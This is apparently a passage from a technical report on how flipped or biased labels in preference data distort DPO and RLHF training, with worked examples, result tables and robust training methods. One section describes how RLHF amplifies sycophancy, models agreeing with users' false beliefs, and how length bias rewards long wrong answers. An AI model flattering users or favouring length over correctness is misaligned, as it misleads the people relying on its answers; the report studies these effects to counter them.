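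A developer can lower β to compensate for the weakened reward, but this only partly corrects the policy, because flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. At a 20% flip rate, no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 4, or 1.39. Setting β to about 0.24 restores the odds of 81 to 1 in the running example. But for a pair that annotators decide 99 to 1, the odds would be about 290 to 1, compared with 9,801 to 1 from clean labels at β = 0.5. For a pair that they decide 55 to 45, the odds would be 1.7 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 from clean labels. The policy would therefore produce the worst responses too often and favor the better response too strongly when the two are close.

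When some labels are flipped, the data also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then under the model A beats C 98.8% of the time. With a 20% flip rate, the recorded rates become 74%, 74% and 79%. But under the model, the two 74% rates would mean that A beats C 89% of the time. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, because no three scores match all the recorded rates.

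We can't tell from the labels whether flips caused the 74%. Annotators who choose A 74% of the time without any flips would produce the same data, and 1.05 would then be the correct gap. Adjusting for a 20% flip rate in that case would overstate how strongly people prefer A.

### The cost in comparisons

More data can make up for uniform flips. Showing that A is ahead requires a lead over 50% that is larger than chance variation would explain. A flip rate of ε multiplies that lead by 1 − 2ε. Chance variation in a recorded share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so shrinking it by the same factor takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%, so 10,000 comparisons with 40% flips are about as informative as 400 clean ones.

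Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error of a whole policy trained with a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate ε. If the policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on d features of the text, the error after n comparisons is at most proportional to (1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n). Keeping this bound constant as ε rises again requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

For a single pair, the factor is the minimum increase in the number of comparisons needed. It is accurate when annotators are nearly evenly split, because clean labels then vary about as much as noisy ones. When annotators choose A 90% of the time, clean labels vary much less than noisy ones, and at a 20% flip rate it takes about six times as many comparisons to estimate their preference equally well. Such a pair needs few clean labels, so the total can still be modest.

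### Flips that depend on length

Real labeling errors are often biased in one direction. Suppose each pair contains a correct and a wrong answer of different lengths. When the correct answer is longer, it wins 90% of the time. When it is shorter, annotators often assume the longer answer is more thorough, and half the labels flip. The formula then gives 0.5 + 0 × 0.9, so the correct answer wins 50% of the time.

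Now fit an additive reward, which gives an answer c points for being correct and l points for being longer. The two recorded rates determine both numbers:

c + l = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

c − l = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

The solution is c = l = 1.10, so the reward model gives length and correctness the same weight. Given two correct answers, it predicts that people will choose the longer one 75% of the time, although the annotators cared only about correctness.

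If the correct answer is longer in half the pairs, the average flip rate is 25%. The next table compares these flips with uniform flips at the same rate. It assumes that β is 0.5 and that the reference policy gives equal probability to correct long, correct short, wrong long, and wrong short answers.

| Labels | Reward for correctness | Reward for length | Correct answers after tuning | Long answers after tuning |
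|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.20 | 0 | 98.8% | 50% |
| Uniform flips, 25% | 0.85 | 0 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Flips only when the correct answer is shorter, 25% on average | 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 90% |

In this example, length-dependent flips leave the policy with more correct answers than uniform flips do, but they are worse because the usual remedies, more data and a lower β, don't correct them. With uniform flips, more data sharpens the estimate of c and brings l closer to zero, so lowering β then favours correct answers of any length. When flips depend on length, more data only confirms the rates of 90% and 50%, and lowering β pushes the share of long answers towards 100%. Where the only long answer is wrong, the reward model gives it the same score as the short correct one.

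*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes two ways in which DPO comes to rely on an irrelevant feature, even with unlimited data. The feature may predict the winner directly. In the length example, label flips raise the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen from exactly half to 70%. The feature may also be correlated with real differences in quality and pick up some of their predictive power. Both problems come from the distribution of the training data, so more comparisons from the same source do not remove them. The data lack pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, which would show that length alone does not make an answer better.

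But annotators may actually want longer responses, so treating every sign of a length preference as noise can remove something people wanted. Annotators who valued length as much as correctness would also produce the rates of 90% and 50%, with no wrong labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers weakened the link between length and reward, either by balancing the training data or by modelling length separately. Both approaches lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

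### How tuning amplifies the error

The longer answer won 70% of the comparisons in the example, yet the tuned policy writes long answers 90% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far tuning shifts any trait of the outputs. For a trait that an output either has or lacks,

change in the trait's share = s(1 − s) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here s is the share of the reference policy's outputs that have the trait. M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs with the trait, M₀ is the same average over outputs without it, and Z is the average over all outputs.

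In the length example, s is 0.5. At β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 81 for correct long answers, 9 for correct short ones, 9 for wrong long ones and 1 for wrong short ones. This makes M₁ 45, M₀ 5 and Z 25, so the share of long answers rises by 0.25 × 40/25, or 40 percentage points, to 90%. The same formula gives a final share of 63% at β = 2, 75% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.25.

Small errors grow in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers annotators whose condition while labelling shifts their choices in a consistent direction. If this raises the share of choices favouring one response from 50% to 55%, the fitted reward gap changes by only 0.20. The tuned policy's odds of giving that response over the other are then 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.5, but 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.1. When the shift recurs across a class of prompts, one style of response gains a steady advantage, whereas random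 errors would partly cancel out.

Tuning can also lead the policy to produce answers outside the range of the training data. Suppose that "longer" meant 100 words longer in the comparisons, and that the reward model adds 1.10 for every further 100 words. A wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one then scores 2.20 higher overall. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the tuned policy at β = 0.5 is 81 times as likely to produce the wrong one. With clean labels, this ratio would have been reversed. The KL penalty offers some protection, because the reference policy may rarely produce such long answers.

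Shapira and colleagues apply their formula to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If annotators reward agreement, the reward model scores it higher, and tuning makes it more common. The effect is small when the reference policy almost always responds the same way, because s(1 − s) is then close to zero. At low values of β, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can dominate M₁ even if most sycophantic answers score badly, so the average reward does not always predict the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues tested several models, datasets and ways of adding the bias. Reward gaps between sycophantic and other answers were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration.

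The same thing happens without further training if a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. In the length example, picking the highest-reward response out of four from the reference policy gives a long answer 84% of the time.

The theory seems to hold in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that reward models have tracked length independently of quality since RLHF was first used on language models. It also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the training comparisons.

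### Fitting individual labels

The calculations so far assume many labels for each pair, so that right and wrong ones average out, but most datasets have only one label per pair. The DPO loss for a single label, −log σ(Δ), keeps falling as the implied reward gap Δ grows and never reaches a minimum. A flexible policy can therefore keep lowering its training loss by increasing Δ for every label, including the wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this problem as treating all labels as ground truth, which can make the model overfit to noise.

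The weighting in the DPO update adds to this. When the policy's implied gap is 2.20 in favour of A, a label for A has a weight of 0.1 and a label for B has a weight of 0.9, so one label for B offsets nine for A. Early in training, the gap is near zero, so both labels have about equal weight and the majority determines the direction of the update. Later, labels that contradict the policy produce the largest updates.

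Many, but not all, contrary labels are wrong. If annotators choose A with probability p = 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, 26 of every 100 labels favour B. Of these, 18 are flipped choices of A and 8 are real choices of B. A model trained long enough to fit all 26 mostly learns errors from them, but discarding them would also remove the real minority preference.

A single label is also weak evidence of whether it was flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that when a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knew the true reward gap would misjudge whether it was flipped at least 1/(1 + e^gap) of the time. That is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 27% for a gap of 1. Mistakes are therefore hardest to spot in close pairs, where annotators probably also make the most of them.

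### Noise experiments with language models

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels, using models that are small by today's standards. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model (T5-XXL) on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter policy (T5-Large) then wrote eight responses to each prompt in two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. The researchers grouped the responses into four pairs, labelled the pairs with the reward model, corrupted a chosen share of the labels and tuned the policy with DPO at β = 0.5. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the tuned policy's output above the reference policy's.

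Each 10-point increase in the flip rate lowered the tuned policy's win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The policy still won more than half the time at a 45% flip rate, but it did worse than the reference policy at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

The algebra of uniform flips predicts this kind of curve even with unlimited data, because A's share also falls slowly at first and then faster. With limited data the fall is steeper, because each pair carries less information as the flip rate rises. The summarisation task had 93,000 training prompts, or about 370,000 pairs. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, these were equivalent to about 60,000 clean pairs at a 30% flip rate but fewer than 4,000 at 45%.

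A stronger KL penalty did not help, and in some of the summarisation runs it made the results worse. A likely reason is that raising β makes the policy move less for a given reward gap, so it learns less from right and wrong labels alike. Gao and colleagues also tried more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, but this clearly hurt performance.

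In later experiments, Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in the data used to fine-tune a language model. Models trained with ordinary DPO got steadily worse as the share of flipped labels rose.

The drop can also be sudden. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports tests of SimPO, a relative of DPO that does not use a reference policy, on Pythia-1B, a small language model. On one dataset, the tuned model's accuracy at identifying the preferred response fell from 98% with no flipped labels to 94% with 10% flipped. Its win rate, as judged by another language model, fell from 65% to 30%. At flip rates from 20% to 40%, accuracy kept falling, to 61%, while the win rate stayed between 22% and 28%. A model can still rank most pairs correctly after its own writing has become much worse, so testing only ranking accuracy may miss the damage.

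### How much noise the data can absorb

The same flip rate does more damage when good and bad responses are harder to tell apart. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. In its model, each prompt is a point in the network's internal representation. The points form two clusters that call for opposite answers, and γ measures how tight each cluster is. The error is the share of new pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly.

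If the clusters are far enough apart, the error very probably stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The limit lies below 50% by a margin that shrinks as the clusters tighten or the data grow. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons makes the margin about eight times smaller. When the clusters are loose, the number of comparisons needed grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so the factor from the simple argument about one pair appears again. As ε approaches 50%, the error rises roughly in a straight line towards that of a coin toss.

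Im and Li tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of statements about AI behaviour. The model's representation separated statements about willingness to make acausal trades much more clearly than statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. As more labels were flipped, accuracy held up longer for the well-separated statements, while for the others it soon began to fall almost linearly. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both sets better and tolerated more noise, and a smaller model did worse at both.

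These results help explain why the same flip rate can be harmless in one project and serious in another. But they measure only whether the model favours the right one of two fixed answers, which is easier than writing a good response. The limit on training steps also excludes the long runs in which a policy memorises individual labels.

### Experiments with simulated robots

In control tasks, researchers can compare uniform and feature-dependent flips directly because the task's own score shows which behaviour is better. Yang and colleagues tested uniform flips on walking tasks with 2,000 comparisons. Their method's performance declined gradually on a four-legged robot as the flip rate rose to 20%, but was largely stable on a two-legged one until the rate reached 20%. The performance of both methods they tested dropped on the four-legged robot once the flip rate approached 50%.

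*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared uniform flips with seven feature-dependent types. A scripted annotator labelled pairs of clips using the true score, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of its labels. One type targeted pairs in which the robot's joints used very different amounts of force, combined with pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. Another used similarity between the clips in place of the difference in force. The next table gives average final scores (higher is better) for PEBBLE, which has no special handling for wrong labels.

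| Task and type of flip | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, uniform | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
| Walker, different force and close scores | 760 | 508 | 216 | 85 |
| Walker, similar clips and close scores | 815 | 464 | 391 | 141 |
| HalfCheetah, uniform | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| HalfCheetah, different force and close scores | 559 | 528 | 356 | 56 |
| HalfCheetah, similar clips and close scores | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

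Flips that combined different force with close scores did more harm than uniform flips in 11 of 12 cases, counting a third task with a four-legged robot. The other types were far less consistent. Across all seven types, three tasks and four flip rates, feature-dependent flips gave a lower average score than uniform flips in 48 of 84 comparisons, or 57%. On a task in which a robot arm presses a button, uniform flips at a 10% rate did more harm than any of the seven feature-dependent types. Each average comes from only five runs with widely varying scores, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

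Feature-dependent errors can do less harm than uniform flips at the same rate. Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model as the annotator for a task in which a cart balances a pole. The model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, yet the policy scored −201, where 0 is best. With uniform flips at the same rate, the policy scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so a wrong label made little difference to the reward. On a harder task, moving a football into a goal, the policy failed with either kind of error at a similar error rate.

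### When the type of error matters

Gao and colleagues compared three types of label noise and found that the harm depended only on the flip rate. The first type flipped every label with the same probability, the second made mistakes more likely when the two responses' scores were closer, and the third caused mistakes by adding random errors to the scores. In all three, the better response was more likely to win than to lose on every pair, and the noise didn't favour long answers or any other style. The experiment therefore shows that these three kinds of undirected error do similar harm at the same flip rate, but it could not have detected the kind of damage in the length example.

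For one type of label noise in the robot experiments, Li and colleagues flipped every label on the pairs that the reward model scored most nearly equal, until they reached the chosen flip rate. At a rate of 10%, this completely reverses a tenth of the pairs, whereas uniform flips still favor the better clip on every pair. The affected pairs also change as the reward model's scores change. Early in training, it may score two clips nearly equal although one is much better. The vision-language model's mistakes, by contrast, mostly fell on pairs that really were close. This probably explains some of the difference in harm, though the experiments did not isolate the effect.

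Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold when flip rates vary from sample to sample, with the average rate in place of ε. This is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to the features the policy learns from. In the length example, the average flip rate is only 25%, well below the limit for a large dataset, but the reward model never learns to rank a short correct answer above a long wrong one.

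An average flip rate can hide reversed preferences on some pairs. Suppose that 60% of labels flip on a quarter of the pairs and none flip on the rest, for an average of 15%. On the affected pairs, a response that annotators choose 90% of the time wins only 42% of its recorded comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer the other one. If 30% of labels flipped uniformly across all pairs, the model would not reverse the order of any pair, given enough data.

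## Which training methods withstand wrong labels?

Robust training methods change how much a single label affects the policy. Some require the flip rate, some require several judgements of each pair, and some use the policy to detect wrong labels. Nearly all assume that all labels are equally, or almost equally, likely to be flipped.

In the formulas below, Δ is the policy's implied reward for the response labelled as chosen minus its implied reward for the other response, and ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) is the DPO loss on that label. Reversing the label changes the loss to ℓ(−Δ).

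### Correcting for a known flip rate

Label smoothing treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. The DPO version, called conservative DPO, has the loss

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) + ε ℓ(−Δ)

This loss has its minimum at Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as Δ grows.

But smoothing adds to the effect of the flips, because on average it has the same effect on the loss as flipping a further share ε of the labels. In the running example, a 20% flip rate lowers A's recorded share from 90% to 74%, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it again, to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 64.4%. The fitted gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59, further from the 2.20 that clean labels would give.

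Debiased DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

debiased loss = ((1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) − ε ℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label. To see why, let Δ be the gap in favour of the response that the annotator really chose. With probability 1 − ε the label survives, and the loss is the formula above. With probability ε it flips, and Δ and −Δ change places. The average is

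((1 − ε)[(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) − ε ℓ(−Δ)] + ε[(1 − ε) ℓ(−Δ) − ε ℓ(Δ)]) / (1 − 2ε)

The two terms with ℓ(−Δ) cancel, which leaves ((1 − ε)² − ε²) ℓ(Δ) / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is ℓ(Δ). With enough data, the debiased loss therefore leads to the same policy as clean labels, and in the example it restores the gap to 2.20.

This works only if the assumed flip rate ε is right. When A wins a recorded share q of the comparisons, the debiased loss in effect replaces q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the example, assuming a rate of 10% corrects too little, giving a share of 80% and a gap of 1.39, while assuming 25% corrects too much, giving 98% and 3.89. At 30%, the formula gives an impossible share of 110%, and the loss falls without limit as the gap grows.

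The same problem arises even with the correct ε if a pair has only one label, because the recorded share is then 100%. The proof is about averages, so it helps only if the policy learns from patterns across many pairs rather than memorising each label.

An older correction puts the flip rate ε inside the logarithm, giving the loss −log((1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)). Under uniform flips, the expression inside the logarithm is the exact probability of the recorded label. Christiano and colleagues used a special case of this correction in their robot experiments to allow for random answers. The correction also restores the gap to 2.20 and keeps the loss on any one label below −log ε, which is 1.61 at a flip rate of 20%.

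### Limiting the pull of each label

Some losses tolerate uniform flips without knowing how common they are. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace the DPO loss with a symmetric loss, meaning one for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is always the same constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−Δ), which falls from 1 to 0 as the gap grows. With uniform flips, the average of any symmetric loss is

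(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) + ε (K − ℓ(Δ)) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(Δ) + εK

Flips rescale the loss and add a constant, but its minimum stays in the same place as long as ε is below 50%.

The next table compares these losses by their slope on one label, which measures how strongly training moves the gap in that label's direction. The policy already favours A by 2.20, and the assumed flip rate is 20%.

| Loss | Pull of a label for A | Pull of a label for B |
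|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Debiased DPO | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| Flip rate inside the logarithm | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With 20% of labels flipped, labels for A outnumber labels for B by 74 to 26, or 2.8 to 1. Under debiased DPO and the older correction, a label for B has 2.8 times as much effect on the gap as a label for A, so the opposing effects cancel and the gap stays at 2.20. Under DPO, a label for B has nine times as much effect, so the gap shrinks. Under label smoothing, even the labels for A reduce the gap.

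The sigmoid loss gives opposing labels equal influence on the gap between two responses' scores, so the majority label keeps widening it. The loss's exact minimum is at an infinite gap, whether annotators split 99 to 1 or 51 to 49. A symmetric loss can therefore recover which response is better but not by how much, and only limited training keeps the policy from fitting a narrow majority as if it were unanimous.

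Nishimori and colleagues prove that getting the ranking right is enough for the tuned policy to earn more true reward, on average, than the reference policy. The guarantee is modest because a policy can beat the reference and still be far from the best one. It holds only with unlimited data and label flips that do not depend on the responses.

The proof holds for one kind of uneven error, in which flips are more common when the better response is in one position, such as on the left of the screen. Averaged over pairs, these flips are equivalent to uniform ones if position is unrelated to content. The example Nishimori and colleagues give, an annotator who always favours the stronger of two models, does not meet this condition because the bias depends on content. Suppose people really prefer the stronger model's response 40% of the time, and 40% of the choices against it are flipped. It then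 wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the recorded comparisons, and a symmetric loss learns the wrong order.

ROPO (robust preference optimization) combines the DPO loss with a sigmoid-based one. The full method also filters out suspicious comparisons and uses rejection sampling, which generates new responses and keeps only some of them.

### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization trains the policy on the least favourable data within a chosen distance of the real data. Earlier versions for DPO, including Dr. DPO, let the whole dataset vary. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes training too cautious, because the worst case can put a lot of weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur. Its method keeps the prompts and responses fixed and varies only the preferences.

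For a pair on which A has a recorded share q, the method considers every share p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

where ρ sets how far the preferences may move. The worst case always contradicts the policy. While the policy favours A, the loss uses q − √(ρq(1 − q)) in place of q, and while it favours B, the loss uses q + √(ρq(1 − q)), with both values kept between 0 and 1. Because this formula is exact, the method adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

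With ρ = 0.04, the method treats A's recorded share of 74% as 65%, which lowers the fitted gap from 1.05 to 0.63. A pair that splits more evenly than about 60 to 40 gets no gap. The method therefore makes the policy cautious but does not correct the flips, because restoring the original preference would require widening the gap to 2.20. This caution makes sense when nobody knows whether a weak majority reflects errors or real indecision.

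The method also needs an estimate of q for each pair, either from several annotators or from a model that gives probabilities. With a single human label, q is 0 or 1, so the permitted range shrinks to a point and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first. They report that in tests where a reward model supplied the probabilities, their method handled noisy preferences better than DPO and earlier distributionally robust versions.

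### Finding individual wrong labels

The methods above apply one rule to every comparison. Others estimate which labels are wrong, usually by checking whether each label conflicts with the policy's ranking, and then discard the suspect ones, give them less weight or reverse them.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts comparisons into three states: clean, flipped and tied. The method standardises the policy's implied gaps using a running average and spread. A large gap in favour of the label raises the clean weight, a large gap against it raises the flipped weight, and a gap near the average raises the tied weight. The loss then uses these weights to combine the DPO loss, the DPO loss on the reversed label, and a term that pushes the gap towards zero.

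A policy that has learned an error could wrongly "correct" good labels, which would reinforce the error. To reduce this risk, Cho and colleagues start with ordinary DPO, phase in the correction gradually and apply it mainly where one state clearly dominates. Without these precautions, the average win rate against DPO on four test sets fell from 59% to 49%.

RW-DPO, the reliability-weighted method from Luo and colleagues, gives each comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1:

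P(recorded label) = w · P(policy agrees) + (1 − w) · P(policy disagrees)

The two probabilities on the right are the policy's predicted chances of the recorded choice and of its opposite. A weight of w = 1 gives ordinary DPO, w = ½ makes the label uninformative, and w = 0 reverses it. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy's predictions contradict the label strongly enough.

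Luo and colleagues prove that their method can recover the direction of the true preferences and most of the flipped labels in a simplified linear model. They assume that ordinary DPO already points in roughly the right direction. Finding every flip from one label per pair is much harder, because it requires reward gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 20,000 comparisons, the gaps must be about 10, which means odds of roughly 20,000 to 1 on every pair, and real preferences are rarely that lopsided.

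Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to set the weights. Weighting can in principle cancel the effect of flips exactly. In the running example, giving labels for A about 3.2 times the weight of labels for B raises the gap from 1.05 back to 2.20. But calculating that ratio requires knowing the clean preference.

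To get around this, Qu and colleagues translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and reward the network for weights that make the policy prefer the same response to both versions. This needs no trusted labels, but it tests consistency rather than correctness, so a policy that always prefers the longer response would pass. The method also takes more computation than simple reweighting, because each step requires a trial update and extra evaluations of the loss.

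### Results with uniform flips

Nishimori and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, then tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The next table shows how often a judge model preferred the tuned model's response to a reference response. Debiased DPO and label smoothing are correction methods. The researchers tested only the loss function from ROPO.

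| Method | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 80.8% | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| Debiased DPO, given the true flip rate | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| ROPO loss | 86.3% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |

The sigmoid loss led DPO by 1.3 points with no added flips and by 2.5 points with 40% of labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, its lead grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points. So around half of its lead at 40% was there before the researchers flipped any labels.

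Luo and colleagues found larger differences when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. They measured win rates against DPO trained on the labels without added flips, so a score of 50% means that a method did as well as that baseline.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
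| Debiased DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing's low scores fit the calculation that it shrinks preferences a second time. The flat scores for PLC-DPO and RW-DPO appeared only after a second pass through the data. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped, and PLC-DPO's fell by a similar amount. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which depend on the policy's gaps and become more useful as training sharpens those gaps.

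Neither method was good at finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped comparisons, along with 11–13% of the others. Between half and three quarters of the labels it marked as suspicious were ones the researchers had not flipped. In this experiment, its settings allowed it only to reduce a label's weight, not to reverse the label.

PLC-DPO applied its corrections to flipped and unflipped labels in proportion to their numbers, as random selection would, so its high win rate probably came from restraining the policy in general rather than from repairing wrong labels. Cho and colleagues did find some ability to detect flips in their own test. With 20% of labels corrupted, a flipped pair had a higher flipped weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Luo and colleagues calculated the corrections from the final model, which may have memorised some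 of the flips by then.

Qu and colleagues tested each method on a 7-billion-parameter model against DPO trained on the same corrupted labels. On summaries of Reddit posts with 20% of labels flipped, label smoothing lost more often than it won, by 22 percentage points. Debiased DPO won more often than it lost by 33 points, Dr. DPO by 44 and the new method by 48. On dialogue with 40% of labels flipped, these three leads shrank to between 22 and 24 points. The learned weights barely differed in that test, averaging 0.52 for unflipped comparisons and 0.50 for flipped ones.

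The benefit of debiased DPO varies widely between these studies. It made no difference for Nishimori and colleagues, added about 4 to 6 points for Luo and colleagues after two training passes, and had a large lead in the study by Qu and colleagues. Training length may explain some of the variation, since its lead in the study by Luo and colleagues was at most half a point after one pass. But Qu and colleagues also used one pass, so the model, the data or the other training settings must matter too.

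Results for other methods also vary between datasets. On unaltered UltraFeedback labels, Cho and colleagues found that ROPO beat DPO with an average win rate of 59.6%, close to PLC-DPO's 60.7%. But across 57 combinations of model, training data and test set, ROPO averaged 46.7% and fell as low as 12.7%, while PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% and never fell below 41.2%.

### The cost when labels are clean

A method designed to handle wrong labels can do harm when there are none. This is easiest to measure in a simulation, where every label is known to follow the true preferences. Luo and colleagues simulated rewards that were weighted sums of 10 or 50 features and chose each method's settings using a set of clean labels. The error in the next table is the distance between the fitted and true feature weights, relative to the size of the true weights. The angle is measured between the learned and true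 preferences, so 0° is perfect and 90° means they are unrelated.

| Method | Error, no flips | Error, 20% uniform | Angle, 20% feature-dependent | Angle, 40% feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.16 | 0.56 | 24° | 58° |
| Label smoothing | 0.24 | 0.61 | 24° | 58° |
| Debiased DPO | 0.45 | 0.30 | 24° | 58° |
| Flip rate inside the logarithm | 0.31 | 0.29 | 22° | 59° |
| Discarding the most surprising labels | 0.72 | 0.30 | 22° | 59° |
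| PLC-DPO | 0.25 | 0.30 | 23° | 59° |
| RW-DPO | 0.18 | 0.29 | 22° | 59° |

When no labels were flipped, discarding surprising labels more than quadrupled DPO's error, and debiased DPO nearly tripled it. Both methods treat ordinary indecision as labeling error, so they exaggerate how strongly people prefer one response. With 20% uniform flips, both had about half of DPO's error. RW-DPO did little harm on clean labels because it leaves a comparison alone unless the policy clearly contradicts it.

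Some symmetric losses can reduce accuracy even on clean data. Nishimori and colleagues trained a network to prefer the larger of two handwritten digits. With no labels flipped, the network ranked 91% of new pairs correctly using the sigmoid loss and 90% using the standard loss, but only 78% using the "unhinged" loss, a straight line that is symmetric but has no upper or lower limit. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 69% with the sigmoid loss, 58% with the standard loss and 62% with the unhinged loss.

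The language-model tests show little loss in win rate from robust methods, and several of these methods beat DPO even when researchers flip no labels. But real preference data already contains some wrong labels, so these tests do not show how the methods perform when every label is right. Limiting the influence of individual labels may also reduce overfitting, whether or not the labels are wrong.

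The correction methods did worse than DPO on another measure, predicting held-out labels. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with no added flips, DPO predicted 66.7% of these labels correctly, RW-DPO 65.1% and PLC-DPO 64.0%. At 30% flips, the differences were larger, with DPO at 65.3% and both correction methods at about 61%, even though the correction methods had much higher win rates. Whether a method looks robust can therefore depend on whether researchers test its writing or its agreement with annotators.

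### Why feature-dependent flips are harder

In the simulation, the feature-dependent flips mostly affected comparisons with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a symmetric distribution, these flips did no more harm than uniform ones. When the distribution was skewed, they pulled the learned preferences towards the irrelevant feature. At a 40% flip rate, every method was about 58° or 59° from the true direction, compared with 9° for a model trained on the correct labels. Luo and colleagues conclude that no method recovered the direction, even though all had clean labels for choosing their settings.

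The earlier length example shows why. Labels were flipped only when the correct answer was shorter, and the reward model ended up giving both answers in such pairs the same score, so neither choice looked surprising. The surprising labels were the 10% that favoured a short wrong answer over a long correct one, and all of these were real choices. A filter that removed them would miss every flip and make the reward for length even larger.

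Correcting for the average flip rate of 25% does not help either. When the correct answer is longer, 90% of the labels favour it, and the debiased formula turns this into an impossible 130%. When the correct answer is shorter, the share is 50% both before and after the correction. The correction therefore strengthens the preference for long correct answers without teaching the model to recognise short correct ones.

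Tests on simulated robots gave similar results. Li and colleagues evaluated RIME, a method that keeps labels close to the reward model's predictions, filters out suspicious ones and reverses some of those. They compared it with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no defence against wrong labels. With feature-dependent label flips, RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on a four-legged robot.

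For comparison, a method chosen at random from four would fall short of the best 75% of the time. RIME fell short more often than that on HalfCheetah but less often on the other two tasks. It was the only noise-robust method in the benchmark, so the results do not show that all such methods fail.

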